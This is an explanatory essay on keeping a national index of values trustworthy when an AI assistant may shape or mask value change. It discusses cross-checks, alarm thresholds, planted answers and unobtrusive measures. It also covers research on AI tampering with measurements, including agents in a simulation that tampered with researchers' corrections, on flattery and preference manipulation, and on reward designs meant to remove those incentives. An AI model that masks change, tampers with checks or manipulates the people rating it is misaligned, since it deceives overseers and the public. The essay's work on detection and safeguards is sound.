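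A year later, on 19 August 2026, the Commerce Department, which contains the Census Bureau and the agency that calculates GDP, posted a new directive on scientific integrity. Platypus Economics' *The sentence that used to protect*, a sharply critical newsletter article, compared it with the version from January 2025. The old directive mentioned "inappropriate influence" ten times and "political interference" four times, always to guard against them, but neither phrase appears in the new one.

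The old directive required a full-time career official with scientific credentials to oversee complaints, and an annual public report on them. The new one allows any senior employee to fill the role, reporting to the deputy secretary, who is a political appointee. It also replaces the public report with confidential reports within the department. The new directive does set out clearer procedures for dealing with scientists who fabricate data.

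Binding regulations under a 2018 law still require both agencies to be free from undue influence, and in most cases bar the Commerce Department from editing their statistical releases. Platypus Economics describes these regulations, but they are hard to reconcile with its conclusion that political officials may now suppress unwelcome findings. However, the change makes violations harder to discover, because outsiders no longer get the annual report. The directive doesn't cover the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which belongs to a different department.

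A government can also avoid a bad number by not collecting it. The Bloomberg Government essay *America's Statistical System Is Breaking Down* (2026) argues that uncollected data turned out to be a bigger threat in 2025 than falsified data. Officials cancelled surveys on food security and police misconduct, and suspended data collection for more than 15% of the sample behind the best-known inflation index. A new index of value change would be easier to cancel than any of these, because no pension or contract would depend on it.

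Private data could fill some of the gaps. But MIT Sloan's *What happens when US economic data becomes unreliable* reports that Cavallo, whose online price data showed that Argentina was understating inflation, and the economist Roberto Rigobon think private figures can only complement official ones. Using private data to measure values is harder still, because the richest private records of what people care about are probably their conversations with AI assistants, which the developers hold.

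### AI systems as interviewers, coders and auditors

The office could have secure funding, a director whom no minister can dismiss, and no links to the developer, and still depend on the system it is supposed to watch. This would happen if, to save money, it used the national assistant to invite people, interview them, score their written answers and analyse the results.

The danger is easiest to see in scoring. Ana writes that success means "a balanced life", a phrase she learned from the assistant. The assistant has also learned to treat the phrase as a sign that someone cares little about status, so it scores her answer that way, though she may only be repeating its wording. Nobody has to intend this error, and the assistant would make it for everyone who uses the phrase. A rival company's model might make it too if it learned from similar text.

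The office could have people score 200 randomly chosen answers without seeing the assistant's scores. If the two scores for an answer typically differ by 10 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. That is small enough to reveal a bias of 3 points but not 1 point. The scorers should also work without an assistant, which may be hard to enforce if they work at home.

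AI systems that measure may yield to different pressures than people do. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested twelve model configurations from four model families, each playing a senior associate on an audit team. In one case, a manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for customers' unpaid bills, while the audit team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million. The model first gave its own estimate. Someone then told it the estimate was too high or too low, without giving new evidence.

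The models revised their estimates when the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank or a reviewer at another firm objected, but in most settings they did not when the objection came from the chief financial officer of the company under audit. Offering a career benefit made them less likely to change their estimates, and their responses described the offer as a threat to their independence. Some models revised only towards the more cautious figure, while others revised in either direction.

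The models resisted clients and inducements, the main threats that auditors' professional rules warn about, but gave way to people whom those rules don't treat as a threat. If this carried over to the statistical office, an AI system that scored answers might ignore a complaint from the developer but lower a score because a new director thought it looked too high. Wang recommends that organisations allow a revision only when someone supplies new evidence, and that they decide deliberately who may challenge the system.

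The experiment used a fictional manufacturer and models without tools. It had no correct estimate to compare against, so it measured how far the models' estimates moved, not whether they became less accurate. It also didn't test a model auditing a copy of itself, which is the situation that matters most for the index.

### How large a gap should raise an alarm

With two independent measures, the office still has to decide when a disagreement is too large to be chance. Suppose it runs its usual survey and pays a university to interview a separate sample of people at home. It standardises each result by subtracting the measure's past average and dividing by its past standard deviation. If r is the normal correlation between the two, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

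√(2 × (1 − r)).

At a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is √0.4, or about 0.63. A common rule is to investigate any difference larger than three standard deviations, which is about 1.9 here.

| Normal correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Gap that raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

If the gaps follow a bell curve, chance alone causes an alarm about once in 370 comparisons. A country that compares 50 regions every year should expect one false alarm about every seven years.

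A test that raises so few false alarms also misses a lot. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the assistant masks one standard deviation of change in the survey but none in the home interviews. The yearly test then has only about an 8% chance of detecting the masking. If the masking continues, the office can average the gaps over four years. If chance differences in one year are unrelated to those in the next, averaging halves the standard deviation of the gap and raises the chance of detection to about 56%, but the country has to wait four years.

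Two measures can agree closely because the same things distort both, which is part of the reason the Texas reading and mathematics tests did. Close agreement is therefore not always the advantage it seems to be in the table. An influence that moves both measures equally leaves no gap between them. Even if the assistant lowers the survey by 2 standard deviations and the home interviews by 1.5, the gap is only 0.5, which looks like chance. The office may do better with a second measure that is less closely related to the first but harder for the assistant to reach.

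The years the office uses to standardise also matter. Argentina's official inflation rose and fell with Cavallo's online figure, and Cavallo could reproduce the official index almost exactly by taking a third of online inflation. If an analyst standardised each series using its own average and standard deviation from those years, a series that was always a third of the other would match it perfectly, hiding the fraud because it showed only in the level. The office must therefore fix the averages and standard deviations using data from before the assistant became widespread, and never recalculate them from later years.

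Few countries will have enough early data to set an alarm threshold precisely. With ten yearly results and an observed correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.95, so the right threshold could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.4. Comparing regions as well as years would narrow this range, but regions tend to move together in the same year, so they add less information than the same number of independent results would.

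An alarm shows that the measures have diverged but not which one is wrong. Klein and colleagues quoted the testing expert Robert Linn's warning that such a divergence "does not prove that NAEP is right" (NAEP is the national assessment). Cavallo addressed this problem by testing the online method in countries where nobody suspected the official figures. The office could similarly check whether the home interviews match the ordinary survey in places where hardly anyone uses the assistant.

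The developer should not train the assistant to avoid alarms, because that would reward any version that kept the two measures close together, including one that masked change in both. Klein and colleagues suggested using separate measures for decisions about individual students and about schools, which reduces the pressure on each measure. For the index, the home interviews could be used only to start an investigation, with no penalty tied to their result. The assistant would still gain from matching them if investigations usually ended in a penalty.

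### Planted answers

The office can check some steps, such as scoring, against known results. In the first year, several people could carefully score 100 written answers and lock the scores away. Each year, the office would mix those answers in with the new ones. If the same answers then scored 3 points lower on average, the scoring would have changed. With a typical error of 10 points per answer, the average would have a standard error of 1 point, so a shift of 3 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

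Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract that uses the same idea, in which an employer randomly changes the thing under observation and checks whether the observer reports the change. The office could secretly raise one region's scores by 3 points in a copy of the data it gives its analysts. Analysts who miss the rise, or explain it away, would probably do the same with a real one. The office could also send actors with fixed opinions to be interviewed, to test whether interviewers steer people.

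Planted answers have to look like real ones. An AI system that recognised a planted answer from ten years ago by its style could score it correctly and treat the real answers differently, so the office would need to replace the planted answers from time to time.

These tests can check what happens after a person answers, but not how Ana's values turn into her answer. To test that step, the office would have to change some people's values by a known amount and see whether the survey measured the change. Doing this would be wrong, and nobody knows how to change values by a known amount.

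### Detecting measurement tampering

AI safety researchers have studied a similar problem in which every available check gives the same false result. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. The paper introduces four text datasets for testing ways to detect tampering.

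In one set, each example is a short computer program about a diamond in a vault. A robber and a protector act in turn, and three measurements then check whether something in the vault is shiny enough, whether something is hard enough, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has altered the other two measurements so that they always pass. All three checks therefore pass even though the diamond is gone.

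The detector learns from simple programs whose measurements are always right and more complicated ones whose measurements may be wrong, without being told which of the complicated ones contain tampering. In the training data, all three measurements were positive in half of the complicated programs, and in a fifth of those, the diamond was missing. Roger and colleagues scored a detector by how often it rated a real success above a fake one. Their best techniques beat simple methods on most of the four sets but fell short of a detector trained on the true answers.

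Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their examples by hand and did not train an AI system to do it. Three years later, two copies of GPT-6 Astra in the coffee simulation by Sugiura and colleagues devised their own ways of tampering, and then also tampered with the researchers' correction.

For an index of values, the simple programs correspond to surveys from before assistants became common, when researchers had good reason to think that several measures agreed because people's values had held steady. The office can't collect more of those surveys. It could survey people who avoid assistants today, but their values may differ from everyone else's, and they still hear the assistant's phrases from their friends.

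The 2023 work also relied on the hope that tampering could be detected from an AI system's internal representations. A model that can predict all three readings in the vault must in some sense represent the rock and the altered measurements, and a detector might learn to find that. An assistant that deliberately masked value change might similarly represent what it was doing. But an assistant that merely picked up the habit during training may have no representation of the survey, and a detector would then find no signs of tampering.

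## Indicators the system cannot affect

Even an honest office with independent interviewers depends on answers that the assistant can influence. Switching to an indicator that the assistant can't affect at all wouldn't help, because it couldn't show the office what the assistant had done. Yearly rainfall and the average height of soldiers in 1900, for example, would be the same whether the assistant had moved people's values by ten points or left them alone.

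The office needs an indicator that the assistant can affect, but only by changing people's values. Medical researchers faced the same requirement when they tried to shorten clinical trials.

### A condition from medicine

Doctors testing a cancer drug want to know whether patients live longer, but finding out can take years, so they would prefer to measure something sooner, such as whether tumours shrink. Researchers call this stand-in a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict rule for surrogates: a test of whether the treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome.

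The main condition behind this rule is that among patients with the same surrogate results, the risk of death must not depend on which treatment they had:

risk of death, given surrogate and treatment = risk of death, given surrogate alone.

Tumour size fails the condition if a drug shrinks tumours but has side effects that kill patients. Blood pressure fails it if a drug lowers blood pressure without affecting heart disease. The blood pressure case resembles masking, because the drug improves the number without improving the patient's prospects.

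For the index, the condition requires people with the same score to have the same values on average, whether or not they use the assistant. Suppose Ana and a neighbour who has never used the assistant start with the same values and the same score. Ana's values then move by six points, but her score reflects only one of them because a direct path hides the other five. Her neighbour's values move by one point. Their scores are still equal, but their values are five points apart.

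Prentice also pointed out that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. The same limit applies to surveys with a long record. Decades of use may show that a questionnaire tracks how values respond to recessions or the passing of generations. But an AI assistant, unlike a recession, can explain to respondents what the word "success" means, so that record is only weak evidence of how the questionnaire performs when respondents use assistants.

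The condition is hard to verify even in medicine. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial planners, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* says that a surrogate can meet the criteria without any causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome, partly because something else may influence both.

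Medical researchers can compare a surrogate with recorded deaths, but nobody observes values directly, so the statistical office can't prove that any indicator meets the condition. It can only look for measures whose direct paths are few and hard to use.

### Traces that people leave

In 1966, ten years before he published his law, Campbell wrote *Unobtrusive Measures* with Eugene Webb and two other colleagues. The book is about measuring people without asking them anything. It describes a museum in Chicago that had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere in the building lasted for years. The wear showed which exhibit visitors liked, and no visitor had answered a question or tried to make a good impression.

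The book recommends such traces as a supplement to interviews, because the two have different weaknesses. Araujo and Neijens explain in *Unobtrusive Measures for Media Research* that the research setting can affect the answers people give in surveys and interviews.

To measure care for others, the office could count the lost wallets that people hand in to the police. Someone who hands in a wallet isn't thinking about the index, and a stock phrase about a balanced life wouldn't change the count. But the assistant could change it without changing anyone's values. It could raise the count by telling finders where the nearest police station was, or lower it by tracing owners and arranging for finders to return wallets directly, which would make the country look less honest. An assistant that planned people's visits to Chicago's museum would have caused a similar problem, because the tiles would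 have worn out fastest around whichever exhibit it listed first.

Traces are also hard to interpret. As eCampusOntario notes in its teaching material on research methods, researchers usually have no access to the people who left them. The office would see fewer wallets but couldn't ask the finders why.

### Records from before the assistant

An assistant can't change what people wrote or said before it existed. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* includes another of the book's examples, using suits of armour to show how human height has changed over the centuries. Letters, diaries and recorded interviews could similarly provide evidence of a country's earlier values.

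However, old records provide only the starting point. To measure change, the office also needs new evidence, which the assistant can influence in all the ways it could before. The assistant can also influence how people interpret the old records. Suppose it scores 1,000 interviews from ten years ago for the office and rates the speakers two points too high on personal success. If people score the new interviews correctly, a real rise of three points will look like a rise of one.

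The office could ask people to score old and new interviews together, in random order and with the dates removed. This would stop them from applying different standards on purpose. But scorers who have picked up the assistant's idea of success may still misread someone who used the word in its older sense.

### Choices that cost something

People can tell an interviewer that kindness matters more than success without giving anything up, but turning down a promotion to look after a parent may require a large sacrifice. An assistant can probably teach someone a phrase much more easily than persuade them to give up a salary. Indicators based on choices that require sacrifice therefore make masking harder, though the assistant can still change how much a person has to give up.

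Suppose the value that adults in a town place on an afternoon of helping at a food bank is spread evenly from £0 to £100, and each of them values the time and trouble it takes at £70. Then the 30% who value helping at more than £70 will help. If the assistant takes over booking and travel arrangements, the time and trouble might fall to £60, and 40% would help. The food bank's records would show a third more volunteers, although nobody would care more about hungry people than before.

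Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, also note that people can choose only among the options open to them, which makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. The office could deal with this by offering everyone the same options. Each year it might give 2,000 people £100 each, in a room without phones, and let them keep it or donate it to a food bank. The assistant couldn't change the terms, and the cost of £200,000 a year is affordable for a national survey.

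The AI system could still change what people believe about the terms. If it had told its users that food banks waste most of their money, fewer of them would donate, even if they still cared as much about the people food banks serve. The office could ask participants what they think food banks do with donations, but it would be relying on survey answers again.

### Comparing users with non-users

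The office can learn more from any of these measures by comparing people who use the assistant with people who have little exposure to it. The assistant has less influence on the second group's results, so they better indicate what would have happened without it.

Suppose half the population uses the assistant. Over several years, users shift 8 points towards personal success and non-users shift 3. An analyst who subtracts 3 from 8 will conclude that the assistant moved its users by 5 points.

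But only 1 of the non-users' 3 points is a background trend that would have occurred anyway. The other 2 came from the assistant through other people, such as friends who repeat its advice and managers who write speeches with it. Without the assistant, users would have shifted by 1 point, so its true effect on them is 7. In general,

difference between the groups = true effect on users − influence passed on to non-users.

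The error grows as more people use the assistant. Suppose the influence people receive from others is 4 points multiplied by the share of the population that uses the assistant, and users get another 5 points from their own use.

| Share who use the assistant | Shift among non-users | Shift among users | Difference | True effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
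| 75% | 4.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

The difference between users and non-users stays at 5 points throughout, so a yearly report based on it would suggest that the assistant's effect on each user had levelled off. The error is proportionally larger for the country as a whole. When half the population uses the assistant, users have moved by 7 points and non-users by 2, so the average effect is 4.5 points. An analyst who assumed that the assistant had no effect on non-users would report 2.5.

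The office could estimate the missing part by comparing towns. If non-users shift by 2 points where a quarter of people use the assistant and by 4 points where three quarters do, a straight line through the two results gives a background trend of 1 point at zero use. Subtracting that from the users' shift gives the right answer. The method fails if influence doesn't rise in a straight line with use, or if it travels between towns. For example, if national television carried one extra point of the assistant's influence to everyone, the line would reach 2 points at zero use, and the office would mistake the extra point for background.

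People who avoid AI assistants may also already differ from everyone else. Random assignment solves that problem. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment before the 2018 US elections in which researchers removed Facebook access for randomly chosen people. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

An experiment that takes an assistant away would be less informative about lasting changes in values. If the assistant had permanently moved all its users by 8 points, people who gave it up would still be shifted by the same amount as people who kept it, and the experiment would find no effect. Randomising who gets the assistant first would work better, for example by releasing it in some towns a year or two before others, but this has to be done before most people are using it.

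If a developer penalised the assistant for the difference between users and non-users, influencing non-users would lower the penalty. When half the population uses the assistant, another 2 points of influence on non-users alone would reduce the difference from 5 points to 3, so the assistant would look less influential although it had influenced more people.

### Rewarding the system as if opinions had not changed

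If the office can't close every direct path, the developer can try to make sure the assistant gains nothing by using one. Researchers have proposed several ways to stop people's values and answers from affecting a system's reward while still training the system to be useful.

Carey and colleagues proposed changing the reward for an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a social media user. The algorithm would receive a reward for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase its reward.

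In the earlier example, the angry post beat the calm one by 5.4 expected clicks to 3.5 because it made the user more likely to click on later posts. If the user's original opinions make later clicks as likely as they would be after the calm post, the angry post scores only 3.4 under the new reward, and the algorithm chooses the calm one. But this works only if the prediction model leaves out the effect of earlier posts. A model trained on ordinary records would learn that people click more after an angry post, so the angry post would regain its advantage. Carey and colleagues suggest building a model that treats posts as independent, or training one on data from people who have each seen only one post.

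This is harder to apply to an assistant that people use for years. Ana's original opinions might be a good guide to what she wants in her first month of using it. But if she has divorced and changed careers five years later, an assistant that still followed those opinions would give her bad advice.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed a more general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate action, and they give people's political beliefs as a possible example. Each action's score is

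the reward it would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action.

They illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and a short cut earns 10, but a person is blocking the short cut. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short cut. Under the new score, the short cut is worth nothing after the push, because the score is still calculated as if the person were standing there, so the robot goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot will take the short cut. An assistant trained like this could similarly adapt to changes in Ana's values that it had no reason to cause.

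The designer has to decide what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways: simulate a trusted system, apply a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or hold it at a fixed value. All three reduced the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts in a simulated recommender, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The calculation is much harder in real life because effects that unfold over more than one step can't be worked out from experiments alone. The designer also needs further assumptions or a good simulation of how people's values change.

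### Separating the action from the feedback

A system can also gain by influencing the people who rate it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the system independently pick two actions at each step, carry out one, and ask a supervisor to rate the other. Training uses only that rating. If the action carried out distorts the supervisor's judgment, it therefore distorts the rating of the other action and does not raise its own.

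Suppose an assistant gives plain answers half the time and flattering ones the other half. Users who haven't just been flattered would rate plain answers 6 and flattering ones 4, but users who have just been flattered add 5 points to any rating. In ordinary training, flattering answers score 9 and plain answers score 6. Under decoupled approval, half of the ratings of each kind of answer come from flattered users, so each kind gains 2.5 points on average and plain answers score higher, 8.5 to 6.5.

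Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The researchers tried approval with two learning algorithms, so the table gives two figures where they apply.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
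| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18%, 26% | 13.4, 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6%, 12% | 13.7, 11.9 |
| Reward it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on anyone recognising tampering. One version of it did as well as a reward that was safe from tampering, with which the agent still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

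The method assumes that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term consequences accurately. In the experiment, the ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. The method also assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally, an assumption that Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings.

An assistant that changes people's values could easily break the assumption of equal effects. Suppose flattered users come to like flattery and add the 5 points only to flattering answers. Even under decoupled approval, flattery would then average 6.5 and plain answers 6. If the assistant flattered people only a tenth of the time, flattery would average only 4.5. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the method may still work when such self-promoting actions are rare enough. An assistant that already strongly influenced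 its users' tastes would be harder to correct.

### Learning a goal without influencing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, asked what it would take for a system to learn its goal from people without being able to influence what it learns. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but can't choose. In simplified notation,

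P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history),

where the sum covers every world the system might be in. What the system does can change how much it knows about which world it is in, but not which goal is right in each world.

The main example is a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker earns 10 points and being a doctor earns 1. If both parents are sure to agree, asking either one only reveals the answer. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

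In a simulated version, an agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided asking either of them because, until it asked, it could count the banker's prize at half its value. It went for the banker's prize and expected a score of 4.9, but its score under the correct goal was −0.1. An assistant with a similar learning process might avoid conversations that would reveal what Ana wants.

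Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent whose goal is whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. If its goal is instead whatever someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope doesn't change the goal. The national assistant's goal could similarly be to serve the values people would have had if nobody had released it.

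Those values are hard to find out. The office could look at non-users, but they shifted by 3 points in the earlier example, and the assistant caused 2 of those points. An assistant that learned its goal from them would be learning partly from its own influence. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that designers must settle a great deal rigorously in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be open to influence. Developers therefore can't easily have both an uninfluenceable assistant and the freedom to correct it when they find a mistake.

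### Side effects and selection

Values can still change after the incentive to change them is removed. In the earlier model of real improvement and masking, an assistant with no reward tied to the index still caused 5 points of drift, although the index measured the drift accurately.

The method of Farquhar and colleagues is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. In the recommender they simulated, tastes drifted even when the system chose articles at random. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves under influences from many directions. This is less reassuring when one assistant advises most of a country, because its influence may all point the same way.

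Developers can also undo the protection after training by releasing the version whose test users drifted least. This selection favours masking even if no version had an incentive to mask. If the developer builds next year's versions from the one released this year, the masking will carry over and may grow stronger.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of selection in their simulated news site by swapping recommenders between groups of readers, so that none would benefit from its own past influence. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each recommender eventually returned to the same readers, so the swapping weakened the incentive but did not remove it. When they repeated the experiment, swapping reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

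To keep the protection, a developer would have to ignore the index when choosing which version to release. Outsiders would find this hard to check, and the developer would find it hard to do if newspapers were reporting the index.

### Choosing a baseline

Since some influence is unavoidable, a regulator might limit its size instead. Kanwal and Tran propose such a limit, which they call bounded influence. It compares how people's preferences develop under an AI system with how they would develop under a baseline:

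gap(t) = distance between expected preferences under the system and under the baseline at time t.

The sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget, B, and no single gap may exceed a maximum, δ. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap at any one time. The formula would also miss some large effects if applied to a national average. If an assistant moved half the population up 10 points and the other half down 10 points, the average wouldn't change, and the assistant would have used none of its budget.

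The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the assistant's users have shifted by 3 points after one year, 6 after two and 8 after three. Without the assistant, they would have shifted by 0, 0.5 and 1, and with regular advice from a human, by 2, 4 and 5.

| Baseline | Gap in year 1 | Gap in year 2 | Gap in year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values at the start | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| No assistant | 3 | 5.5 | 7 | 15.5 |
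| Human adviser | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

With a budget of 10, the assistant far exceeds it under two of these baselines and stays well within it under the third, although its effect on people is the same in every row.

Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest that the right baseline may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect harm such as addiction or discrimination. Under that baseline, an assistant that helped gamblers lose interest in betting would use up its budget.

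In their study of simulated recommenders, Carroll and colleagues considered two other baselines. One was users' initial preferences, which they called very crude because people's tastes change anyway. The other was how preferences would shift if a recommender showed items at random, which roughly approximates having no recommender. They acknowledged that no list of safe changes is likely to be complete, so a system that stays close to the list will avoid some harmless changes.

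Ashton and Franklin object that such baselines ignore what people think about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and so would be glad if a recommender brought about the change. They argue that a system should learn which changes a person would welcome, and perhaps ask for consent first. But they admit that a recommender could change which preferences people want to have before asking for their consent.

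The office could reduce that risk by asking people, before they start using the assistant, which changes they would welcome. The assistant could not have influenced these answers, but they would leave out any change that people could come to appreciate only through experience, including some the assistant might have helped them discover.

Better measurement can't settle which baseline is right, because every row of the table uses the same figures for the assistant's users. Choosing a baseline means deciding how much influence a country is willing to accept, and from whom. A developer who had seen the results would have an obvious reason to choose the human adviser as the baseline, so someone else should choose before the first results are in.
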